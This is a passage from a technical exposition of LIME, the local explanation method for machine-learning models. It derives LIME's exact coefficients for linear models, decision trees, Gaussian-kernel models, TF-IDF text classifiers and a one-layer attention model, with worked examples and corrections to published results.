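If LIME draws its samples around the data mean and relies on weights to make the fit local, the regression averages the gradient around the weighted samples' mean $\tilde\mu$ rather than around the instance. For $f(x)=x^3$ and a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the average slope is $3m^2+3s^2$. With an instance at 2, data mean 0 and $\sigma=\nu=1$, the weighted samples have mean 1 and variance 0.5, so the coefficient is 4.5, while the true slope at the instance is 12.

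This matters when a user turns binning off in the software. The package then draws each feature around its training mean and, according to its code, measures distance on the standardised values. In those units $\mu=0$, $\sigma=1$ and $\nu=0.75\sqrt d$. With ten features, $\tilde\mu$ is only 15% of the way from the data mean to the instance. The package can also sample around the instance, which moves the centre there, but the spread is still 0.92 standard deviations in every feature, so the result averages slopes over a wide region. Either way, the coefficient is an average slope multiplied by the feature's training standard deviation.

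Reducing the bandwidth would narrow the region but make the weights more uneven. With ten features, sampling around the instance and $\nu=0.5$, 5,000 weighted samples carry about as much information as 30 equally weighted ones. C-LIME avoids this by drawing its samples close to the instance. Tan and colleagues likewise argue that sampling near the instance works better than using weights to impose locality.

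### Explanation as function approximation

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) places eight explainers in one framework. Each approximates the black-box model with a linear model near the instance, and they differ in the distribution of the perturbed inputs and the loss that the linear model minimises. C-LIME uses Gaussian noise and squared error. SmoothGrad uses the same noise but matches the linear model's gradient to the black-box model's, instead of matching their outputs. The plain gradient is the limit of SmoothGrad as the noise goes to zero.

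The version of LIME in this framework either keeps a feature's value or sets it to zero, instead of using quartile bins. For a linear model, this gives the coefficient $a_j\xi_j$, the slope times the input, whereas C-LIME gives $a_j$. Han and colleagues confirmed the difference on 100 test points, using a linear regression that predicts countries' life expectancy from 20 features. SmoothGrad and plain gradients recovered the regression weights, while LIME, Kernel SHAP and three other methods recovered the weights times the inputs.

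They argue that zero-one LIME does not truly approximate a function with continuous inputs, because the surrogate and the model take different inputs. The surrogate can miss all of the model's behavior between "on" and "off". For $f(x)=\sin(\pi x)$ at $\xi=1$, the model returns zero both at the instance and when the feature is set to zero. LIME's coefficient is therefore zero, even though the slope at the instance is $-\pi$, which is as steep as this function gets.

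Han and colleagues propose judging an explainer by whether it recovers the black-box model when that model is linear. For continuous data, they therefore recommend C-LIME, SmoothGrad or plain gradients. This test is sensible for someone who wants to know how the output responds to a small change, but less suitable for the grower who wants to know why the predicted yield is low. Slope times input at least depends on the field's potassium level, although it uses zero as the baseline, which may not be realistic.

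Their experiments also show that the results of an evaluation depend on its perturbations. They tested how well each method identified features that were unimportant to a neural network's prediction, by changing those features and measuring how little the prediction changed. When they set the features to zero, the methods built on zero-one perturbations did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. Such a benchmark partly measures whether the explanation method and the evaluation use the same perturbations.

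A theorem in the same paper generalises this. However well a linear explanation fits a nonlinear model in one neighbourhood, its maximum error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest maximum error that any linear model could achieve over all inputs. The proof uses a neighbourhood that includes an input where the explanation fails. That input may be far from the instance, so the theorem doesn't establish how far an explanation can be trusted.

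*Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of MAPLE, an explainer that weights training rows using the structure of a tree ensemble and then fits a linear model to them. Its neighbourhood depends on neither bins nor raw distance, so which samples count as "near" is a modelling assumption as well as a matter of geometry.

Two papers from 2025 describe limits on what a user can learn from even a correct gradient. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* argues that a user learns nothing tangible about a model from a single local explanation without also assuming that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. The slope at one point is compatible with almost any behaviour a short distance away. C-LIME's average covers a region of known size, but a steep rise and a steep fall within that region can still cancel out.

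*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out that LIME can give weight to *suppressor variables*, features that help a model only by removing noise from other features. Suppose one sensor measures a signal plus background noise, and another measures only the noise. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first. Its gradient gives the noise sensor a weight of −1, which correctly describes the model, but that sensor alone is useless for predicting the signal.

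### When a coefficient is a gradient

In the limit and without a penalty, the relation between LIME's coefficient for feature $j$ and the partial derivative $\partial_jf$ depends on how LIME samples and codes the features. We write $\sigma_j$ for the standard deviation of feature $j$ in the training data.

| Version of LIME | Linear model with slope $a_j$ | Smooth nonlinear model |
|---|---|---|
| No bins, samples around the instance (C-LIME) | $a_j$ | average of $\partial_jf$ around $\xi$ |
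| No bins, samples around the data mean, raw distance | $a_j$ | average of $\partial_jf$ around $\tilde\mu$ |
| Package with bins turned off | $a_j\sigma_j$ | $\sigma_j$ times the average of $\partial_jf$ around $\tilde\mu$ |
| Bins, raw distance | $a_j$ times a factor that varies with $\nu$ and $\xi_j$ | signed sum of slopes |
| Bins, default distance | $a_jv_j$ | signed sum of slopes |
| Features kept or set to zero | $a_j\xi_j$ | depends on $f$ only at "on" and "off" values |

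C-LIME's coefficients equal the gradient at the instance if the model is linear or quadratic, whatever the noise level. The gradient of a quadratic function is linear, so its average over a symmetric distribution centred on the instance equals its value there. For other models with a continuous gradient, the coefficients approach the gradient at the instance as the noise shrinks to zero.

The whole vector of coefficients is proportional to the gradient only if every feature has the same factor. For a linear model, this means equal standard deviations if the bins are turned off in the package, and equal values of $v_j$ with the default bins. The $v_j$ are equal, for example, when all features have the same distribution and the instance falls in the same bin of each. If the factors differ, LIME can rank the features in a different order from their slopes.

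For a nonlinear model with bins, integration by parts gives the exact connection. Let $g_j(t)$ be the weighted average output when feature $j$ has the value $t$, and let $F_{\text{in}}(t)$ and $F_{\text{out}}(t)$ be the weighted shares of samples with $x_j\le t$ among those inside and outside the instance's bin. If $g_j$ has no jumps, then

$$\beta_j^f=\int g_j'(t)\,\big(F_{\text{out}}(t)-F_{\text{in}}(t)\big)\,dt .$$

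Slopes below the instance's bin, where $F_{\text{in}}$ is 0, count positively, and slopes above it, where $F_{\text{in}}$ is 1, count negatively. If the instance is in the highest or lowest bin, no two slopes count with opposite signs, and under the default distance the coefficient is $v_j$ times a weighted average of the slopes across the feature's whole range. In the lowest bin, $v_j$ is negative. If the instance is in a middle bin, slopes on the two sides count with opposite signs, so the coefficient can be zero for a steep straight line and large for a peak whose slope at the instance is zero.

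## Decision trees and kernel models on tabular data

Unlike linear models, which have no interactions between features, decision trees and Gaussian-kernel models usually have many. LIME's limit explanations for these two kinds of model still have exact formulas, because both are sums of products of functions of a single feature.

### Products of one-feature functions

A model is *multiplicative* if it is a product of functions of one feature each, $f(x)=f_1(x_1)f_2(x_2)\cdots f_d(x_d)$. After weighting, the features of LIME's samples are independent, so the weighted average of $f$ is the product of the weighted averages of the $f_k$. For feature $k$, let $\text{in}_k$ be the mean of $f_k$ in the instance's bin, and let $\text{out}_k$ be the average of the means of $f_k$ in the other bins. The weighted average of $f_k$ over all bins is $g_k=q\,\text{in}_k+(1-q)\,\text{out}_k$.

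The coefficient of feature $j$ is the average output with that feature in the instance's bin, minus the average output with it elsewhere. Only the $j$-th factor differs between the two averages, so

$$\beta_j^f=(\text{in}_j-\text{out}_j)\prod_{k\ne j}g_k .$$

Proposition 5 in Garreau and von Luxburg's paper is the same result in a longer form. Their appendix extends it to any weight that is a product over features, such as a Gaussian weight on raw distances.

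The bandwidth affects a coefficient only through the averages $g_k$ of the other features. If no factor is negative, these averages can't be negative either, so the bandwidth can change the coefficient's size but not its sign. The fertiliser model from earlier was also a product, but its rainfall factor was negative for dry fields, so the bandwidth could flip the sign of a coefficient.

Some common models are already multiplicative. Poisson regression, which predicts counts, exponentiates a linear score, and the exponential of a sum is a product. Trees and kernel models are sums of such products. Because the limit explanation is linear in the model, the explanation of each sum is the sum of the explanations of its terms.

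### A model that is 1 in one box

Suppose a model warns greenhouse owners about mildew. It returns 1 when humidity and temperature are both in their top quartiles and 0 otherwise. The instance is a humid greenhouse with its temperature in the lowest quartile. The model returns 0 for it and would do so at any humidity.

Without weighting, LIME's samples are spread evenly over 16 cells. Four of these have top-quartile humidity, and the model returns 1 in one of the four, so its output averages 1/4 there and 0 in the other twelve. The coefficient of humidity is the difference, 1/4. For temperature, the output averages 0 in the four coldest cells and 1/12 in the other twelve, so the coefficient is −1/12.

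Proposition 6 in the paper covers any function that is 1 on a box $A$ and 0 elsewhere, provided that the box has sides parallel to the axes and lies within one cell. It uses two quantities:

- The *relative importance* $I(A)$ is the share of the samples landing in the box's cell that also land in the box. It is 1 if the box fills the cell, and close to the ratio of their volumes if LIME's samples are spread fairly evenly within the cell.
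- The *bin distance* $d(\xi,A)$ is the number of features in which the instance and the box lie in different bins.

Let $\lambda_k$ be the probability that a value drawn from the box's bin of feature $k$ falls inside the box, so that $I(A)=\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_d$. If the instance is in the same bin as the box, $\text{in}_k=\lambda_k$ and $\text{out}_k=0$. If it isn't, $\text{in}_k=0$ and $\text{out}_k=\lambda_k/(p-1)$. Substituting these into the product formula gives

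$$\beta_j^A=\begin{cases}\;\;\,q^{d-1}\,I(A)\,e^{-d(\xi,A)/2\nu^2}&\text{if the bins of feature } j \text{ match,}\\[4pt]-\dfrac{q^{d-1}}{p-1}\,I(A)\,e^{-(d(\xi,A)-1)/2\nu^2}&\text{if they don't.}\end{cases}$$

With two features, four bins and a very large bandwidth, $q=1/4$ and the exponentials are 1. A matching feature gets $I(A)/4$ and a non-matching one gets $-I(A)/12$. In the mildew example the box fills its cell, so $I(A)=1$ and the formula agrees with the direct count.

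| Greenhouse | Model's output | Humidity, no weighting | Temperature, no weighting | Humidity, default bandwidth | Temperature, default bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humid and hot | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Humid, not hot | 0 | 0.25 | −0.08 | 0.22 | −0.11 |
| Hot, not humid | 0 | −0.08 | 0.25 | −0.11 | 0.22 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

Without distance weighting, LIME gives humidity the same coefficient in a cold greenhouse as in one with mildew. The default bandwidth reduces the coefficient in the cold greenhouse by only about a third. How cold the greenhouse is makes no difference, because the distance counts how many features fall in a different bin, not how many bins apart they are.

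Six of the sixteen cells match the box in exactly one feature. The model is constant in all six, yet LIME gives the matching feature a large positive weight. Garreau and von Luxburg plotted LIME's explanations for such a box as a grid with an arrow in each cell. The arrows get smaller away from the box, except in cells that line up with it along an axis.

### Trees and forests

Each split in an ordinary decision tree compares one feature with a threshold, so every leaf is a box. Garreau and von Luxburg cut the leaves along LIME's bin boundaries so that each piece lies in a single cell. They then multiply each piece's explanation by its leaf's value and add up the results.

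The product formula also works for a whole leaf, so the cutting isn't strictly necessary. Here, $\text{in}_k$ is the share of samples in the instance's bin that satisfy the leaf's condition on feature $k$, and $\text{out}_k$ is the average of the corresponding shares in the other bins. A feature that the leaf doesn't restrict has a factor of 1 and drops out, so a leaf at depth 3 involves at most three features. The formula also applies to every leaf of every tree in a regression forest.

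The paper tests the theory on trees of depth 3 fitted with CART, a standard algorithm for growing trees, on training data uniform between −10 and 10 in each feature. One tree learned the sum of the features and the other the sum of their squares. The coefficients from 100 runs of LIME with default settings agreed with the values calculated from the leaves. A tree of depth 3 has at most seven splits, so it can use at most seven features. If the target function depends on more, LIME gives the features the tree doesn't use a weight of zero, which is correct for the tree but not for the target function.

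Another experiment shows the alignment effect on a fitted tree. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a tree on a function of two features with a single bump and explained its predictions at three points. The weights were high at the point near the bump, as one would hope. The other two points were far from the bump but in the same bin as it along the first feature, and that feature's weight stayed high at both, as the theory predicted.

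### Gaussian kernels

In a Gaussian-kernel model, a bump with centre $\zeta$ and width $\gamma$ is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{-\|x-\zeta\|^2}{2\gamma^2}\right)=\prod_{k=1}^{d}\exp\!\left(\frac{-(x_k-\zeta_k)^2}{2\gamma^2}\right),$$

which is again a product of one-feature functions. To use the product formula, we need the mean of each factor in each bin. Suppose that LIME samples a bin from $l$ to $u$ with a truncated Gaussian whose parameters are $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Completing the square gives the mean as

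$$\frac{s}{\sigma}\;\frac{\Phi\!\left(\frac{u-m}{s}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{l-m}{s}\right)}{\Phi\!\left(\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{l-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}\;e^{-(\mu-\zeta_k)^2/2(\gamma^2+\sigma^2)},$$

$$m=\frac{\gamma^2\mu+\sigma^2\zeta_k}{\gamma^2+\sigma^2},\qquad s^2=\frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2}{\gamma^2+\sigma^2},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Garreau and von Luxburg checked the resulting coefficients against 100 runs of LIME on a bump of width 10, with 10 and with 20 features, and the two matched.

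If the bump is narrow compared with the bins, its factor is close to zero in every bin except the one that contains $\zeta_k$, and the bump behaves like a box. The paper shows this for two features with uniform data between −10 and 10, ten bins per feature and a bump of width 1. The weights are small in cells far from the bump, except along the row and the column that contain its centre.

For example, if the centre is at (1, 1), in the middle of a cell, the mean of each factor is 0.90 in the centre's bin, 0.18 in the two neighbouring bins and 0.001 in the next two. At the centre, with the default bandwidth, both features get a weight of 0.14. At (1, 9) the model's output is about $10^{-14}$, but the first feature still gets a weight of 0.10 and the second gets −0.02.

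Since every factor of a bump is positive, changing the bandwidth cannot reverse the sign of a coefficient for a single bump. The reversal that Garreau and von Luxburg found on the Wine data must therefore come from summing bumps whose contributions differ in sign.

### Does the effect fade with more features?

Garreau and von Luxburg expect these unwanted weights to be less visible in high dimension because alignments are less common there. They also suspect that local variation matters more than the unwanted weights in complicated models.

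This is true of a box that restricts many features. At the default bandwidth, the factor $q^{d-1}$ is 0.34 for two features but 0.000007 for ten. With ten features, the chance that any of 5,000 samples lands in the box's cell is about 0.5%, so LIME would almost always return zero for every coefficient.

However, the number of columns in the table matters less than the number of features that the box restricts. If the mildew table had eight more columns that the model ignored, they would drop out of the formula. They would also widen the default bandwidth, so the weight of humidity in a cold greenhouse would rise slightly, from 0.22 to 0.24. Shallow trees and boosted ensembles of small trees consist of boxes that restrict only a few features. When a box restricts more features, the instance is more likely to align with it in at least one. If the instance's bins are random, the probability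 is 44% for two restricted features and 94% for ten.

Complicated models may also do better because a feature's effects can cancel in the average when it raises the output in some regions and lowers it in others. A feature that mostly acts in one direction keeps its weight even at instances where it doesn't affect the output.

An experiment in *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows the same problem in a model that switches between two linear functions. The model has six independent features, uniform between −1 and 1, and returns $x_1+x_2$ when $x_6\le0$ and $x_3+x_4$ otherwise. When $x_6$ is negative, a local explanation should leave out $x_3$ and $x_4$. In 50 runs with the package's default settings, only 53% of the features LIME ranked in its top two were active at the instance. The paper's method, which groups instances by how much each feature helps to predict their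 outputs, reached 97%.

Amoukou and Brunel derive a formula for Shapley values, which have the same problem, and leave a LIME formula to future work. For this model, the product formula already provides one, because $x_1$ counts only when $x_6\le0$, so it contributes the product of $x_1$ and a step function of $x_6$. At the default bandwidth and with $x_6$ negative, an active feature gets 0.52 times its linear factor $v_j$, and an inactive one gets 0.48 times. These multipliers are so close that the ranking depends mostly on which bins the values fall in.

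The reported scores are better evidence that the problem exists than of its size. For this model, exact Shapley values are $0.75x_j$ for active features and $0.25x_j$ for inactive ones, so they should separate the two groups much better than LIME does. Yet the reported score for Shapley values is 41%, which is lower than LIME's.

### A true comparison that is easy to misread

Garreau and von Luxburg call the weights on aligned features undesirable because an explanation should be local, and a function that is flat around the instance gives no local reason to credit any feature. This standard is too strict for trees, which are flat around almost every point, even inside a bump, so a strictly local explanation would nearly always be zero. A useful explanation of a tree has to cover a region that extends at least to the nearest splits.

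One can also defend the coefficient of 1/4 as the correct average difference in predicted mildew between humid and dry greenhouses, with humid ones higher, taken over all temperatures. It is wrong only if someone reads it as the effect of changing the humidity in this greenhouse. An owner who read it that way might buy a dehumidifier to lower a risk that is already zero.

The defence is weaker when LIME is used to explain why the model gave this particular output. The model predicts zero mildew risk because the greenhouse is cold. Warming the greenhouse would change the prediction and drying it would not, but at the default bandwidth LIME gives humidity a bar about twice as long as temperature's. The surrogate also predicts 0.14 for this greenhouse, while the model predicts 0.

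A smaller bandwidth ranks the two features correctly. Humidity's weight is $3e^{-1/2\nu^2}$ times the size of temperature's, so temperature has the longer bar when $\nu$ is below about 0.67. As $\nu$ approaches zero, humidity's weight approaches 0 and temperature's approaches −1/3. This is practical with two features, since each cell receives about 300 of the 5,000 samples. But with ten features and $\nu=0.37$, the expected total weight of all the samples is about 0.01, while the instance alone has weight 1.

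### Measuring distance on the raw inputs

As a remedy, Garreau and von Luxburg suggest a distance that depends on more than the zero-one features. Suppose LIME's temperature samples are spread evenly between 10 and 30 °C, the top quartile starts at 25 °C, and the sample weights fall off as a Gaussian with a width of 4 °C. The weight LIME gives humidity in a humid greenhouse is then the weighted share of samples above 25 °C.

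| Temperature of the greenhouse | Weight of humidity, default distance | Weight of humidity, raw distance |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5 °C | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 17.5 °C | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 12.5 °C | 0.22 | 0.001 |

With raw distances, the unwanted weight shrinks as the real distance grows. But *Explaining the Explainer* shows that raw distances can also set a linear feature's coefficient to zero or flip its sign, so the change that helps with trees can make explanations of linear models worse.

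The user must also decide how many degrees of temperature count as much as one percentage point of humidity. Categorical columns make this harder. *LIME and Neighborhood*, a textbook chapter, mentions a rule that uses the average standard deviation of the numerical columns to weight a categorical mismatch. But it says distances on mixed data remain hard to define properly.

Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *s-LIME* that making the weights more local has a limit, because LIME's surrogate may degenerate as the bandwidth goes to zero. They therefore studied the bandwidth together with the region from which LIME samples. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) compares LIME with a method that fits its surrogate to samples from a small region. That method matched the classifier better near the instance on an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons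 and on four public datasets, even after LIME's kernel width had been tuned for each dataset. This result supports Tan and colleagues' preference for moving the samples rather than reweighting them.

In high dimensions, a local explanation may apply to hardly any real inputs. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) gives a theoretical example in which every locally linear explanation either has a large error in its region or covers very little of the data.

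A user who suspects an alignment effect can check for it without changing LIME by moving one feature at a time into each of its other bins, keeping the instance's other values fixed, and querying the model. For the cold greenhouse, changing the humidity leaves the output at 0, while raising the temperature to the top quartile changes it to 1. With ten features and four bins per feature, this takes 30 queries, compared with LIME's 5,000. However, testing only one value per bin can miss a leaf narrower than the bin.

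## Text: what removing words measures

For tabular data, LIME's coefficient is a difference of two averages because the weighted features are independent. In text, word deletions are dependent because LIME first draws how many words to delete. The exact coefficient that Mardaoui and Garreau derived for a word therefore also involves all the other words in the document.

### Why a difference of averages fails

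If a sample still contains "good", it has probably lost few words, so it probably still contains "pizza". In a long text, when samples are not weighted, "pizza" remains with probability 2/3 if "good" remains and 1/3 if "good" is removed.

Suppose a model returns 1 if "good" is present and 0 otherwise. A difference of averages would give "good" the correct value of 1. But it would also give "pizza" 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, although that word has no effect on the output. To avoid this, the regression has to account for how the output varies with the other words.

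The weights reduce the dependence between words but do not remove it. Let $\psi(t)$ be the cosine weight of a text that has lost $s$ of its $d$ distinct words, where $t=s/d$. At the default $\nu=0.25$, $\psi(t)$ is about 0.50 for $t=1/2$ and 0.0003 for $t=1$. With these weights, "pizza" remains in the text with probability 0.76 when "good" is present and 0.56 when it is absent, so a difference of averages would still give "pizza" 0.20.

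### The closed form

All the constants in the formula come from the *α coefficients*. For $m$ distinct words, $\alpha_m$ is the average of the weight $\pi$, counted as zero whenever the sample has lost any of the $m$ words:

$$\alpha_m=\mathbb E[\pi z_1\cdots z_m]=\frac1d\sum_{s=1}^{d}\psi\!\left(\frac sd\right)\prod_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{d-s-i}{d-i}.$$

The product is the probability that $m$ given words remain after $s$ deletions. Without weighting, the sum equals $(d-m)/((m+1)d)$, which is close to $1/(m+1)$ for a long text, so $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are about 1, 1/2 and 1/3. With weighting at the default bandwidth, they are about 0.50, 0.35 and 0.27. The ratio $\alpha_1/\alpha_0$ is the average share of the text's words that a weighted sample keeps, about 70%. A tabular sample with ten features matches the instance in only 27% of them.

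Proposition 2 of the paper gives the limit for word $j$ as

$$\beta_j^f=\frac1{c_d}\Big(\sigma_1\,\mathbb E[\pi f(x)]+\sigma_2\,\mathbb E[\pi z_jf(x)]+\sigma_3\sum_{\ell\ne j}\mathbb E[\pi z_\ell f(x)]\Big),$$

with

$$c_d=\alpha_0\big(\alpha_1+(d-1)\alpha_2\big)-d\alpha_1^2,\qquad \sigma_1=-\alpha_1,$$

$$\sigma_3=-\frac{\alpha_0\alpha_2-\alpha_1^2}{\alpha_1-\alpha_2},\qquad \sigma_2=\sigma_3+\frac{c_d}{\alpha_1-\alpha_2}.$$

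The formula is easier to read once we compare two words. Because $\sigma_2$ exceeds $\sigma_3$ by $c_d/(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)$, any two words $j$ and $\ell$ satisfy

$$\beta_j^f-\beta_\ell^f=\frac{\mathbb E[\pi z_jf(x)]-\mathbb E[\pi z_\ell f(x)]}{\alpha_1-\alpha_2}.$$

Samples that keep both words contribute equally to the two expected values, so they cancel. The difference between the two words' coefficients is therefore the weighted average output over samples that have $j$ but not $\ell$, minus the weighted average over samples that have $\ell$ but not $j$. The denominator $\alpha_1-\alpha_2$ is the total weight of either group. This holds exactly for every bounded model, bandwidth and length of text. If "good" has a coefficient 0.4 higher than "pizza", samples that have "good" but not "pizza" score 0.4 higher on weighted average than samples that have "pizza" but not "good".

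This determines the differences between the coefficients but not their average. Because LIME treats all words alike, the average of the $d$ coefficients equals the slope from regressing the output on the number of words kept. The number of words kept varies over a range of about $d$ while the output stays bounded, so the average is at most of order $1/d$.

### What a coefficient means in a long text

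Combining the gaps with the average gives

$$\beta_j^f=\bar\beta+\frac{1}{\alpha_1-\alpha_2}\Big(\mathbb E[\pi z_jf(x)]-\frac1d\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}\mathbb E[\pi z_\ell f(x)]\Big),$$

where $\bar\beta$ is the average coefficient. Now let the bandwidth go to infinity and the text be long. Then $\bar\beta$ is negligible, $\alpha_1-\alpha_2$ is about 1/6, and each word survives about half the time, so $\mathbb E[z_jf(x)]$ is half the average output over texts that contain word $j$. The result is

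$$\beta_j^f\approx3\Big(\mathbb E[f(x)\mid w_j\in x]-\frac1d\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}\mathbb E[f(x)\mid w_\ell\in x]\Big).$$

This agrees with the approximation in the paper's supplement. The main text gives the expression only up to a numerical constant and leaves out the factor of 3. The "good" model shows why the factor is needed. Its average output is 1 when "good" is present and about 2/3 when some other word is present, and multiplying the difference of 1/3 by 3 gives the correct coefficient of 1.

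For a long text, the coefficient of word $j$ is also the average effect of deleting that word from texts that have already lost some of their other words. In this average, a text that keeps a share $r$ of its words has weight proportional to $r(1-r)\psi(1-r)$. If LIME weights all samples equally ($\psi$ constant), texts with about half their words count most. At the default bandwidth, the weighted average share of words kept is 0.63. At a very small bandwidth, only texts with a few deletions count, and the coefficient approaches the effect of deleting the word from the original text.

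### Words that matter only together

Suppose a model returns 1 when $k$ given words are all present and 0 otherwise, like a filter that looks for "money", "back" and "guarantee" in the same message. The expected value $\mathbb E[\pi z_jf(x)]$ is then $\alpha_k$ for one of the $k$ words and $\alpha_{k+1}$ for any other word. The gap between their coefficients is therefore $(\alpha_k-\alpha_{k+1})/(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)$. Without weighting,

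$$\alpha_k-\alpha_{k+1}=\frac{d+1}{(k+1)(k+2)\,d},$$

so the gap is exactly $6/((k+1)(k+2))$, whatever the length of the text. The other words get coefficients close to zero, which leaves each of the $k$ words with about 1, 0.5 or 0.3 for $k=1$, 2 or 3. (Shapley values would give each of them $1/k$.)

| Words that must all be present | Each word's coefficient, $\nu=0.05$ | Default, $\nu=0.25$ | No weighting |
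|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The values in the table are for a long text. They fall as $k$ grows because deleting "money" changes the output only if "back" and "guarantee" are still there. They rise as the bandwidth shrinks because LIME then gives more weight to nearly complete texts, which usually contain both words.

Mardaoui and Garreau build small decision trees from such products. One tree returns 1 if a Yelp review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". As a formula it is

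$$f=z_{\text{food}}+(1-z_{\text{food}})\,z_{\text{about}}\,z_{\text{everything}},$$

which is a one-word model plus a two-word model minus a three-word model. We can add up their explanations because the limit is linear in the model. For a review with 29 distinct words at the default bandwidth, "food" gets 0.56, "about" and "everything" get 0.20 each, and the other words get almost nothing. In the paper, 100 runs of LIME matched the calculated values, with the word at the root of the tree ahead of the other two. A deeper tree added 1 for "bad" and another 1 for "bad" together with "character". This gives "bad" a coefficient of about 1.6 and "character" about 0.6, and the paper likewise reports more weight for words that appear at several nodes.

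The explanation of the "food" tree ranks the words sensibly, although deleting any one of them from the review would not change the prediction. Without "food", the other two words still trigger the rule. LIME assigns importance to all three words because it also samples texts with several words removed at once. A strictly local explanation would give each word zero importance, as with trees on tabular data.

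At a bandwidth of $\nu=0.05$, the formula gives this tree coefficients of 0.17 for "food" and 0.08 for the other two words, less than half their default values. The paper, however, says the coefficients change only slightly at bandwidths of 0.05 and 0.35. It correctly says that their order stays the same.

Mardaoui and Garreau also could not prove that a word the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, as an unused feature does in a table, and in fact it need not. For a model that looks for two given words, their formula without weighting gives every other word a coefficient of exactly $-1/(d(d-1))$, where $d$ is the number of distinct words in the text. The coefficient is −1/6 when there are three distinct words but only about −0.001 when there are 29, which is far too small to notice among the sampling noise.

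### Linear models and TF-IDF

Many text classifiers are linear in the *TF-IDF* values of the words. TF-IDF stands for term frequency times inverse document frequency, and it is high for words that are frequent in the document but rare in the collection. If word $j$ occurs $m_j$ times in a document, and $N_j$ of the $N$ documents in the collection contain it, the normalised version is

$$\phi_j=\frac{m_jv_j}{\sqrt{\sum_\ell m_\ell^2v_\ell^2}},\qquad v_j=\log\frac{N+1}{N_j+1}+1 .$$

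The denominator scales the vector to length one, so a model $f=\sum_j\lambda_j\phi_j$ is linear in the TF-IDF values but not in LIME's zero-one features. If LIME deletes half the words of a review and no single word dominates the sum under the root, that sum halves and the value of every remaining word rises by a factor of about $\sqrt2$.

For a long text, the paper's approximation is

$$\beta_j^f\approx1.36\,\lambda_j\,\phi(\xi)_j .$$

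The coefficient is thus the word's contribution to the score, $\lambda_j\phi(\xi)_j$, multiplied by a constant of about 4/3. The constant would be 1 without the rescaling, which makes the word contribute more in LIME's shortened texts than in the original. The constant is an average of the factors by which the contribution grows. Ranking the words by coefficient gives the same order as ranking them by contribution.

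Mardaoui and Garreau derive 1.36 for an infinite bandwidth, but to their surprise it also fits their runs at the default bandwidth very well. Two errors seem to offset each other. The first is that they replace the average of $1/\sqrt{r}$, where $r$ is the share of words kept, with $1/\sqrt{\text{average of } r}$, which is always too low. Doing the integrals exactly gives 1.6. The second is that an infinite bandwidth ignores the default weights, which favour nearly complete texts, where the rescaling is milder.

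| Bandwidth $\nu$ | Constant for a long text | Paper's approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.06 | 1.36 |
| 0.25 (default) | 1.31 | 1.36 |
| 0.35 | 1.39 | 1.36 |
| no weighting | 1.60 | 1.36 |

These values also fit the paper's other experiments. At $\nu=0.35$ the approximation still worked, but at $\nu=0.05$ it was always too large in absolute value. The paper suggests the large-bandwidth assumption and the ridge penalty as possible causes. For a review with 29 distinct words, the penalty shrinks the differences between coefficients by only about 2% at this bandwidth, so most of the gap must come from the constant.

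The rescaling gives even a word with $\lambda_j=0$ a small coefficient, about $-0.66f(\xi)/d$ at the default bandwidth. In a review with a positive score, a filler word takes up part of the vector's fixed length and so reduces the weight of the words that affect the score. Its small negative coefficient is correct because deleting it raises the score slightly.

### The word "came"

The bandwidth can also change the sign of a word's coefficient. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the coefficient of "came" in one explanation against the bandwidth $\nu$. It was negative near $\nu=0.1$ and positive above 0.2, including at the default of 0.25. They do not consider this default satisfactory.

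As with tables, a reversal like this requires words to interact in the output, since LIME recovers a model that is linear in the zero-one features exactly at every bandwidth. The phrase "not bad" shows how it can happen. Suppose "bad" lowers a review's score by 0.6 on its own but raises it by 0.4 when "not" is also present:

$$f=z_{\text{bad}}\,(z_{\text{not}}-0.6).$$

The coefficient of "bad" is the two-word value from the earlier table minus 0.6. It is 0.29 at $\nu=0.05$, 0.03 at the default and −0.10 without weighting. An explanation of why this review scored well should give "bad" a positive coefficient, since the word raised the score. A large bandwidth gives more weight to samples without "not", in which "bad" lowers the score.

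### A one-layer attention model

Trees and linear models are far simpler than the transformers that now process most text. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) extends the analysis to a classifier with a single layer of *attention*, which transformers use to combine information from different words.

In each of the model's $K$ heads, the token at position $t$ (here a word) has an attention weight $\alpha_t$ and a score $s_t$, which depends on the head's value matrix and the final linear layer. The weights are positive and add up to one over a window of $T_{\max}$ positions, including the empty positions after the end of the text. The head returns the weighted average $\sum_t\alpha_ts_t$, and the model averages the heads' outputs. To remove a word, the analysis replaces it with an "unknown" token instead of deleting it. The package does this only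 in its word-order mode.

Theorem 5.1 of the paper approximates LIME's limit for a word at position $t$ as

$$\beta_j\approx\frac{3}{2K}\sum_{\text{heads}}\big(\alpha_ts_t-\alpha_{h,t}s_{h,t}\big),$$

where $\alpha_{h,t}$ and $s_{h,t}$ are the attention and score of the unknown token at the same position. The theorem assumes that the bandwidth is large, that no word repeats, and that the text is long but still much shorter than the window.

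This formula needs correcting. If every token gets the same attention, the model is linear in the zero-one features, and LIME returns the bracketed term with a constant of 1, not 3/2. The error comes from a step in the proof that treats all numbers of deletions as equally likely even when a given word has survived, although a word is more likely to survive when fewer words are deleted.

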